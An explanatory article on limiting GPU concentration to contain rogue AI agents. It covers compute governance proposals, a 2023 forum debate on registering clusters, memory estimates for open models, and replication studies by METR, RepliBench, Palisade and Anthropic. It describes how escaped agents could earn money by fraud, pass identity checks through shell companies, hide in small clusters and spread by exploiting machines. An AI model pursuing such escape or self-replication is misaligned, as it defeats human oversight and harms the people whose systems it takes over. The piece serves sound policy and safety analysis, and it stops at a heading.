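# Restricting GPU Concentration to Limit Dangerous AI Agents, and the Case Against Cloud-Based Control of Compute

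## GPUs, AI agents and the ways governments could limit them

Restrictions on GPU concentration limit how many AI chips anyone may keep in one place without telling a government or getting its permission. Most are still proposals. Their supporters hope to stop the spread of dangerous AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites. Agents need hardware to run on, so if every large group of chips sat in a registered or monitored data centre, a dangerous agent would have few places to run unnoticed. Most people would then use the more capable models through a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers over the internet. Producing a dangerous model takes an enormous amount of hardware, but running one takes far less, and much of the dispute depends on this difference.

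### What a GPU does for an AI model

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers designed the first GPUs to draw images, as the AI Now Institute's *What is "compute", and why does it matter?* explains. AI researchers adopted them because AI models also need many similar calculations that are largely independent of one another. In debates about regulation, "GPU" often also covers other chips built for AI, such as Google's TPUs. "Compute" means computing power in general and the hardware that supplies it.

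An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. To train it, the developer runs huge amounts of text or other data through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that its predictions improve. This work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to an estimate in Sastry, Heim and colleagues' *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

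Inference means running a trained model, whose weights no longer change, to answer questions. Large AI companies use a lot of compute for inference because they serve so many people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference, for around a billion users, and research and training. But those users share many copies of the model. Sastry and colleagues thought in 2024 that "perhaps only a few dozen chips" would be enough to run a single copy, at a time when AI supercomputers held tens of thousands. Anyone who obtains the weights can also skip training. Weights are a file that people can copy, leak or steal, and the developers of open-weight models put theirs online for anyone to download.

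A large model needs several GPUs because its weights don't fit in the memory of one. To work at speed, a GPU needs the weights in its own fast memory, which holds 141 gigabytes on Nvidia's H200 and 288 on its newer B300, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, so the weights alone would take up eight H200s or four B300s. Each chip holds part of the model, and the chips have to exchange intermediate results for every word of the answer, so a slow connection leaves them idle much of the time. Training is even more demanding because thousands of chips must keep combining their adjustments to the same weights. Engineers therefore use very fast links to join GPUs into a cluster, a group that can work on one model. Smaller models fit on one chip and don't need a cluster, which matters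 for any rule that works by counting chips.

### Rogue agents and where they could run

A rogue agent is one that acts outside the control of any person or organisation responsible for it. It might have escaped from a developer's systems, or a user might have started it and lost the means to stop it. The greatest worry is autonomous replication, in which an agent copies itself to new hardware and keeps running without human help. Sastry and colleagues raised the possibility that a future model could "spread itself like a computer worm" by hacking through networks. They added that the danger might be greater before a model's release, because a model used inside its developer's company could more easily access private code and its own weights.

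However it escapes, the agent needs chips to run on. With money and a plausible identity, it could rent them from a cloud provider. It could also buy them, but someone would have to take delivery and plug them in, so it would probably need a human helper, who might not know who the customer is. Or it could steal computing power by breaking into someone else's machines and running there.

Sastry and colleagues were not very worried about this last route. They argued that an owner who detects intruders, for instance from unusual energy use, can easily expel them. That seems right for a well-run data centre, but it depends on somebody watching, and an agent with copies on many machines would lose only one copy each time an owner expelled it.

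### The case for governing compute

The 2024 paper is the usual starting point for the idea that governments should regulate AI through its hardware. Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere. They credit T. Hwang with an early version of the idea in 2018, and the United States had already been restricting sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. The paper added a general argument, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* later repeated almost point for point.

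The argument starts from the observation that models trained on more compute tend to be more capable. Developers had been doubling the compute used to train notable models about every six months, a 350-million-fold rise in thirteen years. A regulator that controls access to compute therefore has some control over who builds the strongest models. Four properties of the hardware make this control practical.

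Large clusters are easy to detect. An AI supercomputer can fill a building the size of several football fields and draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. At 10.2 kilowatts for each server of eight, the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A site like that requires permits and a power supply, and it usually shows up in satellite images. It is harder to establish what runs inside, since most large data centres hold general-purpose computers. An owner who wanted to hide a cluster could also build it underground.

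Owners can also deny access to chips, since whoever holds a chip can unplug it. Two users cannot use the same capacity at the same moment. Data and algorithms are different because anyone can copy them once they are published. The paper cites the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the encryption algorithm RSA as an example.

Chips can also be counted. Officials can measure each one's speed, memory and link bandwidth, so a law can set a clear threshold. Finally, because few firms make chips, a government needs the cooperation of only a handful of companies.

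Trained models did much worse on the same tests, scoring low on detectability and quantifiability and only medium on excludability. This is a problem for anyone mainly worried about rogue agents, because a trained model is what an agent would copy from machine to machine. According to the paper, individual copies run on relatively little compute and are extremely hard to find, so governments should step in earlier, while developers are still building the model. In the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, Haydn Belfield, one of the paper's lead authors, compared governing models at the point of deployment to "chasing shadows".

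The paper also recommends leaving small-scale compute alone, to protect ordinary users' privacy and avoid concentrating power. But a limit meant to stop agents from running may have to cover some small-scale hardware too. How much it must cover depends on how much hardware a dangerous agent needs.

### How concentrated the supply is

The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing very fine circuits, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Its share of all contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the fast memory that AI chips use.

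Chip design is less concentrated. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at over 90%. Its share of total AI compute, which includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, is a little over 60% according to Epoch AI and about three-fifths according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). That share may fall. A JPMorgan strategist calculated that Nvidia GPUs make up only 39% of the computing infrastructure that leading AI labs have arranged to buy, according to a Chinese news report, Eastmoney's *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026). A regulator might then have to deal with more designers but still only one main manufacturer, since Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all depend on TSMC for their processors.

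Ownership is concentrated as well. Researchers count different chips in H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for an H100. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The measure is based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* cautions. Epoch AI estimates that the industry had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, and all Chinese customers together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use.

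This concentration is convenient for a rule about very large clusters, because the rule would bind only a few companies. The AI Now Institute regards the same concentration as a harm in itself, since it entrenches the firms that already dominate the industry. Concentration helps much less with a rule about small clusters. Epoch AI cites a very uncertain estimate that smugglers and others shipped over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s to China in 2024 despite American export controls. That is about half a percent of the world total and hardly changes the balance between countries, but it is enough to fill 12,500 servers of eight chips each. Epoch AI's figures show total capacity growing about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so even if the share of chips diverted stays constant, the number diverted keeps rising.

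### Four points of control

A government can limit how many GPUs sit in one place. A registration threshold requires owners to declare any cluster above a given size. A cap is stricter and forbids larger clusters, or allows them only in monitored data centres. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 included a registration threshold for clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data centre. At the H100 speed that Sastry and colleagues use, that is roughly 100,000 H100s, so the rule applied to frontier model training and did not affect a stray agent. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

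Governments can also regulate who may rent GPUs. The usual tool is a know-your-customer rule, which requires providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Sastry and colleagues suggest that for very large jobs, providers should also ask for the results of a safety audit before granting access.

A third approach is for manufacturers to build GPUs that communicate at full speed within a pre-authorised group and only very slowly with anything outside it. Each GPU would work normally, but nobody could connect thousands of them into an efficient training cluster. The right speed limit is an open research question, and a bad choice would hamper harmless work that also needs many chips.

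The last point of control is the ability to switch the chip off. In the version that Sastry and colleagues describe, a small co-processor on the chip holds a digital certificate, which the regulator renews periodically. If the certificate expires, the chip slows down or stops. They see an obvious danger that criminals, or even a misaligned AI system, might get hold of the switch and use it against computers that people depend on, and they call such hardware controls highly speculative. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts still disagree about chip-based verification between states, with views ranging from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

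Strictly speaking, a limit on GPU concentration is a rule about how many GPUs may be in one place. Rental checks, communication limits and remote shut-off can help enforce such a rule, but a government could adopt any of them without it. The rule does not restrict how many GPUs a person may own in total, so somebody could spread a thousand of them over a thousand houses and try to make them work together over the internet. Sastry and colleagues define a cluster as any amount of compute that works as a single system, even when its parts are far apart. A law that counted the chips in each building would not limit a cluster spread thinly across many buildings.

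Opponents of these measures raise three main objections. The first concerns open access. They argue that a tight limit would stop people from running capable open-weight models on their own machines and leave them dependent on the companies that own the data centres. The second concerns privacy, because monitoring what people compute would reveal things about them or their business that they have good reason to keep private. The third concerns feasibility. Opponents argue that a limit loose enough for the public to accept would soon stop very little, because better algorithms and cheaper chips keep reducing the hardware that a given capability requires, and smugglers and hidden clusters get around the rules.

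## The 2023 proposal to track every cluster that could run a dangerous AI

In December 2023, two commenters on the forum LessWrong argued over whether governments could contain a rogue agent by tracking every cluster big enough to run one. They were responding to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #43* (2023), an issue of his weekly newsletter about AI. The exchange is useful because both commenters estimated how much hardware a dangerous agent would need, and those estimates can now be compared with real models.

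### A register of clusters

The first commenter, who had worked on software for self-driving cars, asked why switching off an AI should be difficult, since a model is an application running on servers that have circuit breakers. The second, a former technical lead at Google, replied that a model with superhuman skill at persuasion, hacking and blackmail could get people to help it, and that they might set up a second copy elsewhere before anyone cut the power.

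The first commenter (the proposer, from here on) answered that the second copy would need somewhere to run. In the comments on *AI #43*, the proposer estimated that a model of the time, still below human level, needed about 128 H100s. Human-level performance might take around 1,000. Superhuman performance might take 2,000, or 10,000 to 100,000, because each further gain in capability seemed to require multiplying the compute. The chips would also need fast links, because the proposer thought the activations (intermediate results) they exchange were far too large for home internet connections.

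Under the 2023 proposal, authorities would track every cluster that could run a model smart enough to be dangerous. If investigators traced an attack to particular racks, they could identify the model running there and blacklist it in every data centre under human control. This would "make betrayal expensive", because a model that turned on people in one place would lose its hardware everywhere. The proposer didn't think this had to slow down AI research, but accepted that countries would have to coordinate and share data.

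The proposer wanted stricter precautions for models that were starting to look worrying. These models would run on dedicated hardware that could not be rented by the hour. Data centres would report in real time which major model was running and how much power it drew. Staff would keep the shut-off breakers within easy reach, and the power lines would be easy to see from outside the building.

The blacklist would be harder to run than the register. A register records where the clusters are, but to enforce a blacklist, data centres would also have to recognise a banned model when somebody loaded it. Comparing files wouldn't be enough, because a little extra training or a change of number format alters the file but leaves the model's abilities much the same.

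### The reply

The second commenter could run an open model close to the level of GPT-3.5 on an expensive consumer machine, though a little slowly. Running a model at the level of GPT-4 took roughly ten times as much hardware. The commenter estimated that a dangerous system might need 10 to 10,000 times as much hardware as GPT-4, or about 100 to 100,000 GPUs. This implies that GPT-4 needs around ten GPUs, less than a tenth of the proposer's figure.

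The critic thought that keeping track of the data centres "probably isn't enormously hard" if a dangerous AI needs 1,000 or more GPUs to run, though human accomplices would make it harder. If it needs 100, tracking becomes more difficult. If it needs only ten, almost any room in a developed country could hide the server.

Rough arithmetic supports this ranking. Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could fill at most 20,000 clusters of 1,000, 200,000 clusters of 100, or two million clusters of ten. The true numbers are much lower, since most chips sit in far larger clusters. A government agency could plausibly inspect thousands of sites, but not millions. Larger clusters are also easier to detect by their electricity use. At 10.2 kilowatts for a server of eight, 1,000 H100s draw about 1.3 megawatts, which a utility would notice, while one server draws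 about as much as a home charger for an electric car.

A register would hardly be necessary if running a dangerous AI took the amount of compute at the very top of the range. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers a scenario in which one AI server and one robot body, alone on an empty Earth, build more and more robots out of salvaged car parts. The story "basically falls apart" if each robot needs 10,000 high-end GPUs to control it. A rogue agent that needed as many GPUs would have similar trouble spreading, because each new copy would require another 10,000. The critic also doubted that anyone would build human-level AI while it was that expensive to run, and expected better chips and algorithms to have reduced the number of GPUs needed by the time it existed.

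The critic's main argument rested on this decline. Algorithms had been improving even faster than chips, so a dangerous model would eventually run on a system too small to monitor. The human brain, which weighs little more than a kilogram and uses about 20 watts, shows that general intelligence doesn't need a data centre. The critic also did not expect the rules to hold perfectly in the meantime, since chips were already reaching China despite American export limits.

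The proposer replied that even if chips became much cheaper, a large model would still need just as many of them, as much power and the same special links. By the proposer's estimate, an H100 cost about $3,200 to make and sold for about $27,000, so its price could fall a long way. This is a fair point about hardware prices, but it doesn't answer the point about algorithms, which reduce the number of cards needed.

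Once monitoring stopped working, the critic would have relied on larger, well-aligned AI systems in secure data centres to police the small rogue ones. Someone would have to work out how to align the larger systems before the amount of hardware needed to run a dangerous AI fell too far. The proposer suggested splitting the policing into thousands of narrow tasks, so that no single system would know enough to betray its operators. The critic, who had led work on large software systems built from many small parts, doubted that such a rigid arrangement could catch a clever opponent.

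### The memory that current models need

The first thing to check is whether a model fits. The memory that the weights take up is

**memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter**

where "parameters" is the usual word for weights when people give a model's size. Developers can store each parameter at different levels of precision. At 16 bits, or two bytes, a trillion parameters take 2,000 gigabytes. At 4 bits, or half a byte, they take 500.

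An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, according to an item on Meta's video models in Jack Clark's newsletter. A trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes up 500 gigabytes, so it needs at least seven H100s, which in practice means one standard server of eight, with 640 gigabytes. Compressing a model to 4 bits after training can make it less accurate, but some developers now design for that format. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters and comes with 4-bit weights, according to *Kimi K2.6 Matches Open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*.

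The table below applies the formula to leading open-weight models. Most of the sizes come from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. The size of Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral released in October, comes from Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* reports that Qwen3.8-27B, a small model, became very popular on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The B300 is the newer Nvidia chip with 288 gigabytes of memory.

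| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | H100s needed | B300s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 | 2 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion | 387 GB | 5 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 5 | 2 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | 560 billion | 280 GB | 4 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 276 GB | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 | 1 |

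These are minimums for the weights alone, and a running model also needs some working memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest of the larger models. It scores 46 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compared with 35 for Hy4 and 33 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It needs three servers of H100s but only one of B300s.

The proposer's figure of 128 H100s looks far too high for running a single copy of a model. That many cards have 10,240 gigabytes of memory, enough for about twenty trillion parameters at 4 bits, seven times as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro has. The figure may have come from a system built to serve many customers at once, which a single agent doesn't need. The critic's implied figure of about ten cards for GPT-4 has proved more accurate.

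None of this proves that a dangerous agent fits on one server. The critic's range of 100 to 100,000 was for a system able to outwit the people hunting it, and no one has shown that today's open models can do that. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that both open and closed models are good enough for tasks of under eight hours. It bases the comparison on data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. A register that began at 128 H100s would miss a server running an agent built on one of these open models.

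Smaller models are even harder to track this way. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Researchers have begun to test whether agents can copy themselves onto such cheap machines.

Some large models can even run without a GPU, on servers that wouldn't appear in any count of GPUs. Most of the models in the table use a design called mixture-of-experts, in which only a small part of the model is used for each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash uses 16 billion of its 552 billion parameters at a time. All 552 billion have to be in memory, because the selection changes from token to token, but at 4 bits per parameter the computer reads only about 8 gigabytes per token. A server whose ordinary memory delivers 400 gigabytes a second could in theory produce 50 tokens a second,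 though real speeds would be lower.

Cannell, another forum writer, explains why rules designed for training have trouble catching inference. Training depends mostly on how fast chips do arithmetic and exchange data, while inference depends mostly on how much memory they have and how fast it is. A threshold in operations per second, like the one in Biden's executive order, therefore suits training, but a rule about running models would have to take memory into account.

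### One agent or thousands

A single agent may not do much harm. People usually worry about large numbers of agents, so it matters how many a server can run at a useful speed. Agents on the same server can share one set of weights, but each needs its own working memory for what it has read and written so far.

A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. The weights of a model the size of Kimi K2.6 fill 500 of those and leave 140. If each agent needs 2 gigabytes of working memory, which is a guess, the server has room for 70 agents. To generate one more token for every agent, the chips have to read nearly all 640 gigabytes. They can read about 27,000 gigabytes a second, so they can do this at most 42 times a second. Each agent would get up to 42 tokens a second, or roughly 30 English words.

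Actual servers run below this ceiling, but even half of it would be faster than anyone can type. Moonshot's own service delivered 62 tokens a second when the company introduced the larger Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

The result depends heavily on how much working memory each agent is assumed to need. Agents that work on long tasks accumulate long histories, and if each needed 7 gigabytes, only 20 would fit on a server. A thousand agents would need 15 servers (120 H100s) under the first assumption and 50 servers (400 H100s) under the second. The proposer's figure of 128 H100s is therefore a reasonable estimate for a thousand agents, though far more than one agent needs.

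The servers in such a fleet don't need to be in the same place, so the register could miss them even though the critic agreed that clusters of several hundred GPUs are easier to find than clusters of ten. Unlike chips that train a model together, agents on different servers only need to send each other messages, and an ordinary internet connection is good enough for that. Fifteen servers in fifteen cities, with seventy agents on each, could run the same thousand agents as a single room full of racks. Limits on concentration would make a rogue fleet harder to assemble and maintain, especially for an agent that has to find a human helper at each site, but they wouldn't cap its size.

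### Consumer cards without links

The proposer also suggested a way to limit the small clusters that a register would miss. Manufacturers would sell the public only cards without the circuits that join GPUs together, leaving these parts off entirely so that nobody could turn them on later. A buyer could use exactly one GPU before performance "falls off a cliff". The cards would still be good for games and for controlling robots, while cards with the circuits would go only to known data centres.

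If this worked, it would restrict home users to models that fit in one card's memory. A card with 24 gigabytes can hold at most 48 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and somewhat fewer once space is set aside for working memory. Qwen3.8-27B fits, but the larger models in the table are all far too large.

Limiting the connections between graphics cards would probably not stop people from combining them, because each card still has to connect to the rest of the computer. Nvidia already leaves its fast NVLink connector off its current gaming cards, but hobbyists still combine several of them through ordinary motherboard slots.

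The loss of speed depends on how the model is divided among the cards. A model is a stack of layers, and each token passes through them in order. If every card holds a slice of every layer, the cards must exchange results at each layer, and a slow link severely reduces speed. If each card instead holds a block of consecutive layers, it passes a result to the next card only after finishing its block. For one token, this result is typically some tens of kilobytes or less, which an ordinary slot can carry easily. A regulator would therefore have to slow down the slots too, which would noticeably affect gamers.

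In the proposer's example, 4,000 people, each with an old gaming card called an RTX 2060, try to run GPT-4 together over home internet connections. The activations would take so long to travel that the group might do no better than one person with a single card and a disk. An RTX 2060 has 6 gigabytes of memory, so the weights of a trillion-parameter model would need 84 of them. If each handover between homes took 30 milliseconds, one token would take 2.5 seconds, and the agent would write about 18 words a minute. The proposer was right that this is too slow for most purposes, though an agent could still use it for work that isn't urgent. The delay comes more from the 84 handovers than from the size of the activations, so several agents could use the chain at once.

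Regulators could also limit the memory on each card. A commenter on *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, a related proposal for licensing GPUs, suggested a cap for enthusiasts' cards that regulators would adjust every year. This at least targets the right quantity, because memory determines which models fit. The proposal's author was sceptical because manufacturers could rearrange the design so that each part stayed under the cap while the whole performed as well as before, then argue that "it's not one GPU, see!" The rule would also affect consumers far more than one confined to data centres. The author preferred to wait until AI work spread over the internet became competitive.

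The 2023 proposal was written mostly with training in mind. It treats a company with 16 H100s as so much less risky than one with 140,000 that regulators could probably skip auditing the smaller company. This is sensible for training, but 16 H100s (two servers) used for inference could run up to 140 agents on the assumptions above.

### How fast the requirement falls

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a more careful account of the trend the critic relied on. They define compute efficiency as the relationship between what a developer spends on training compute and the performance of the resulting model. Efficiency rises when chips do more calculations per dollar or when better algorithms need fewer calculations.

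They separate two consequences. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, and by 2021 it cost $5. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model than before. This also helps big spenders, who can stay ahead while others reach their earlier level.

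The performance effect means that the largest developers will usually be the first to encounter a new dangerous capability, and there are few enough of them for a regulator to watch. The access effect means that the same capability will later reach smaller companies and finally individuals, so a fixed threshold that covers everyone who could train a given model today will miss more of them each year.

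According to figures cited in the paper, GPUs used in machine learning doubled their performance per dollar about every two years, and the compute needed to train an image classifier to a given standard halved about every nine months. Together, these rates would cut the cost 45-fold in three years. The proposer had allowed 25 years before home users could run something like GPT-4, assuming that compute per dollar would double every two and a half years, which would make compute a thousand times cheaper over that period. At the paper's two rates, the same thousandfold drop would take about five and a half years.

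That calculation is rough because its rate of algorithmic progress comes from training image classifiers up to 2022. The memory needed to run a language model of a given ability may shrink faster or more slowly. It also varies between models of similar ability. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 29% fewer parameters than Hy4, but scores 324 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index to Hy4's 327.

More recent figures measure how quickly capabilities reach the public. Mozilla puts the lag between the best closed and best open models at about 4.4 months, and a Hugging Face report from this autumn puts it at two to five months. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best open model's score rose from 22 to 54 in the year to April 2026, while the best closed model's rose from 35 to 60. Both gains are consistent with the performance effect, but the gap narrowed from 13 points to six.

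Open weights make the access effect much faster than the paper's basic model predicts. For simplicity, Pilz and colleagues assume that people have access only to the capabilities of models they train themselves. Anyone who downloads an open model instead has to wait only the few months until somebody publishes the weights, and may then need only a single server to run it.

The best open models have also been getting bigger. Kimi K2.6, the best in April, needs seven H100s, and Kimi K3, which Moonshot introduced in the summer with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs 18. If this continues, a limit on small clusters could prevent people from running the newest open models on unregistered H100s for a time. It wouldn't prevent them from running last year's models, which is a serious problem if one of those is already dangerous.

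Pilz and colleagues propose much the same fallback as the critic did in 2023. The largest developers could use their lead to defend everyone else, for example with systems that detect cyberattacks by weaker models. They warn that this won't work against every danger, because some technologies favour the attacker. Even with a very good AI model of proteins, defenders might not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a worse model.

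## Tests of whether AI agents can spread to new hardware by themselves

A capable model may fit on a single server, but a rogue agent still has to get hold of the server, install a working copy of itself and keep that copy running. Researchers have studied these steps since 2023 by testing real models and estimating what an agent could afford. If the steps are easy on unregistered hardware, a limit on large clusters won't do much to contain such an agent.

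### Whether an agent could pay for its own hardware

METR introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) examines how such replication might happen on a large scale. Copies of an escaped model would have to earn money, obtain chips and avoid being shut down, and METR found no decisive barrier to any of these steps.

Fraud is one possible source of income. METR estimated that agents with 5% of the market for business email scams, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment, would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Agents can't legally sign contracts for GPUs, but METR thought they could probably use shell companies to pass basic identity checks. They could also buy gaming cards, which by METR's estimate made up about a tenth of the world's inference compute. The agents could split their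 hardware into many small clusters. METR consulted specialists and concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of these, which would make it impractical for authorities to shut down the whole network.

Lawful users would have far more GPUs than the agents. If the agents made $300 million a year and spent it all on renting H100s at $2 an hour, or $17,520 a year each, they could afford about 17,000 of them. That is less than 0.1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. A lawful company running the same model could also do any honest job more cheaply, because it wouldn't have to hide, or replace machines that the police had seized.

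This makes it unlikely that rogue agents would outgrow everyone else, but agents running on 17,000 H100s could still do a lot of damage. Criminals can make money from fraud and extortion without undercutting honest businesses. At the earlier rough estimate of 70 agents per eight-GPU server for a trillion-parameter model, that hardware would run about 150,000 agents.

METR gave lower priority to a specific test threshold for rogue replication and concentrated on measuring general autonomy and the ability to adapt. It analyzed what a very competent agent could afford. Other researchers set out to test whether any real model was that competent.

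### Testing the steps separately

Researchers at Fudan University reported in late 2024 that two open-weight models had made running copies of themselves, one with 70 billion parameters in 50% of trials and one with 72 billion in 90%. According to the forum post *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, the models only copied themselves to a separate filesystem. They didn't have to break into another computer or pay for one.

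The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a much broader set of tests called RepliBench in April 2025. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided replication into four domains:

- obtaining resources, such as money and access to computers
- getting a copy of the weights out of the developer's systems
- installing that copy on new compute
- keeping it running there for a long time

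Black and colleagues wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five frontier models on them. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of solving a task at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine families on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent machines from cloud providers, write programs that spread themselves and copy out model weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass know-your-customer checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that the models weren't yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly.

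Giving the models ten attempts is generous, since a failed break-in can alert the victim. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can't do. Identity checks caused the models more trouble than the hardware did, which gives some support for regulating rentals as well as counting chips.

### Palisade's test of the full sequence

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported on models that broke into a computer, installed a set of weights there and started a working copy. Euronews (2026) said this was reportedly the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication. The researchers gave each target machine one of four common types of security flaw and didn't tell the agent which one, so it had to find a way in by itself. Each copy received the same instructions as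 the original and could attack the next machine.

The abstract of the paper by Palisade Research gives these success rates:

| Model running the attack | Weights it copied | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |

The 6% and 81% success rates in the abstract come from two different families of model. The 6% is the bottom of the range for Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Many news reports said that the success rate had risen from 6% to 81% in a year, which The Decoder presents as progress among frontier models, but the abstract describes no such rise. Palisade also tested older Claude and GPT models, so a comparison between generations is possible, but not from these two numbers.

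Anthropic keeps the weights of Opus 4.6 private, so Opus installed a Qwen model on the target instead of copying itself. The 81% therefore also isn't strictly a rate of self-replication. The Qwen model would have to make the next jump with its own, weaker abilities. If it was Qwen3.6-27B, the chance of two successful jumps in a row would be about 27% (0.81 × 0.33), compared with 66% if every copy were as good as Opus.

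The result for Qwen3.6-27B matters more for limits on GPUs because this model copied its own weights and needed only a single A100, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU. In one run it spread from a machine in the United States to others in Canada, Finland and India, leaving a working copy in each country. Successful jumps took about 50 minutes on average. If every copy could make another that quickly, one copy would become a thousand in a little over eight hours.

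It would run out of targets long before that. Live in the Future lists several conditions that favoured the attacker. A competent administrator would have fixed the flaws in the target machines, all the targets had GPUs that could run the model, and the researchers had explicitly told the agents to replicate. The software that carried out the agents' commands approved them automatically.

Most vulnerable computers on the internet don't have a GPU with enough memory to run such a model. A rule that kept large GPUs in well-run data centres would make suitable targets even scarcer, though it might not stop the agent from breaking into other machines. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals who use agents to automate familiar attacks than about agents acting on their own. The rule would hinder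 those criminals less, because they can rent a model that runs in somebody else's data centre.

Palisade's agent and a similar prototype both depended on finding GPUs. The prototype, a computer virus by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, runs its AI model on the GPUs of the machines it takes over. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that it succeeded about 37% of the time overall. In an earlier issue, *Import AI 432*, Clark (2025) had argued that AI models were so large that self-spreading AI would have to run parasitically on other people's machines. The next question was how small and cheap those machines could be.

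### Anthropic's experiments with cheap devices

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, the study most directly relevant to GPU limits. They concluded that small models "may be months away" from being able to copy themselves across consumer devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. They tested different parts of the problem separately.

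A conventional worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) contains instructions for the devices its author had in mind, whereas an AI model could work out how to use a device nobody had prepared it for. In an experiment on unfamiliar hardware, Zhou and Freeman found that a model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on eight of the nine types they tried. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) lists Qwen3.5-9B among the models in the study.

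The researchers also let small models write notes for their successors. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the first generation completed the setup task 45% of the time and the best of the later generations 84%. The weights stayed the same, so the improvement came from the notes. A population of such agents might get better at spreading without further training, which matters because training is the part that needs large clusters.

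In another experiment, the researchers bought and connected 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each, or $825 in total. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, so each ran a small piece of it. Together they generated 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly 18 English words a minute, which is about the speed estimated earlier for GPT-4 on a chain of 84 old gaming cards.

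The third experiment tested the whole process of spreading. The researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices, isolated them with a firewall and planted an AI worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself over and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. None of the other open-weight models tested completed the full sequence. Zhou and Freeman report that models stronger than GLM-5.2 can also complete it, while models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them.

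### The gap between the two kinds of model

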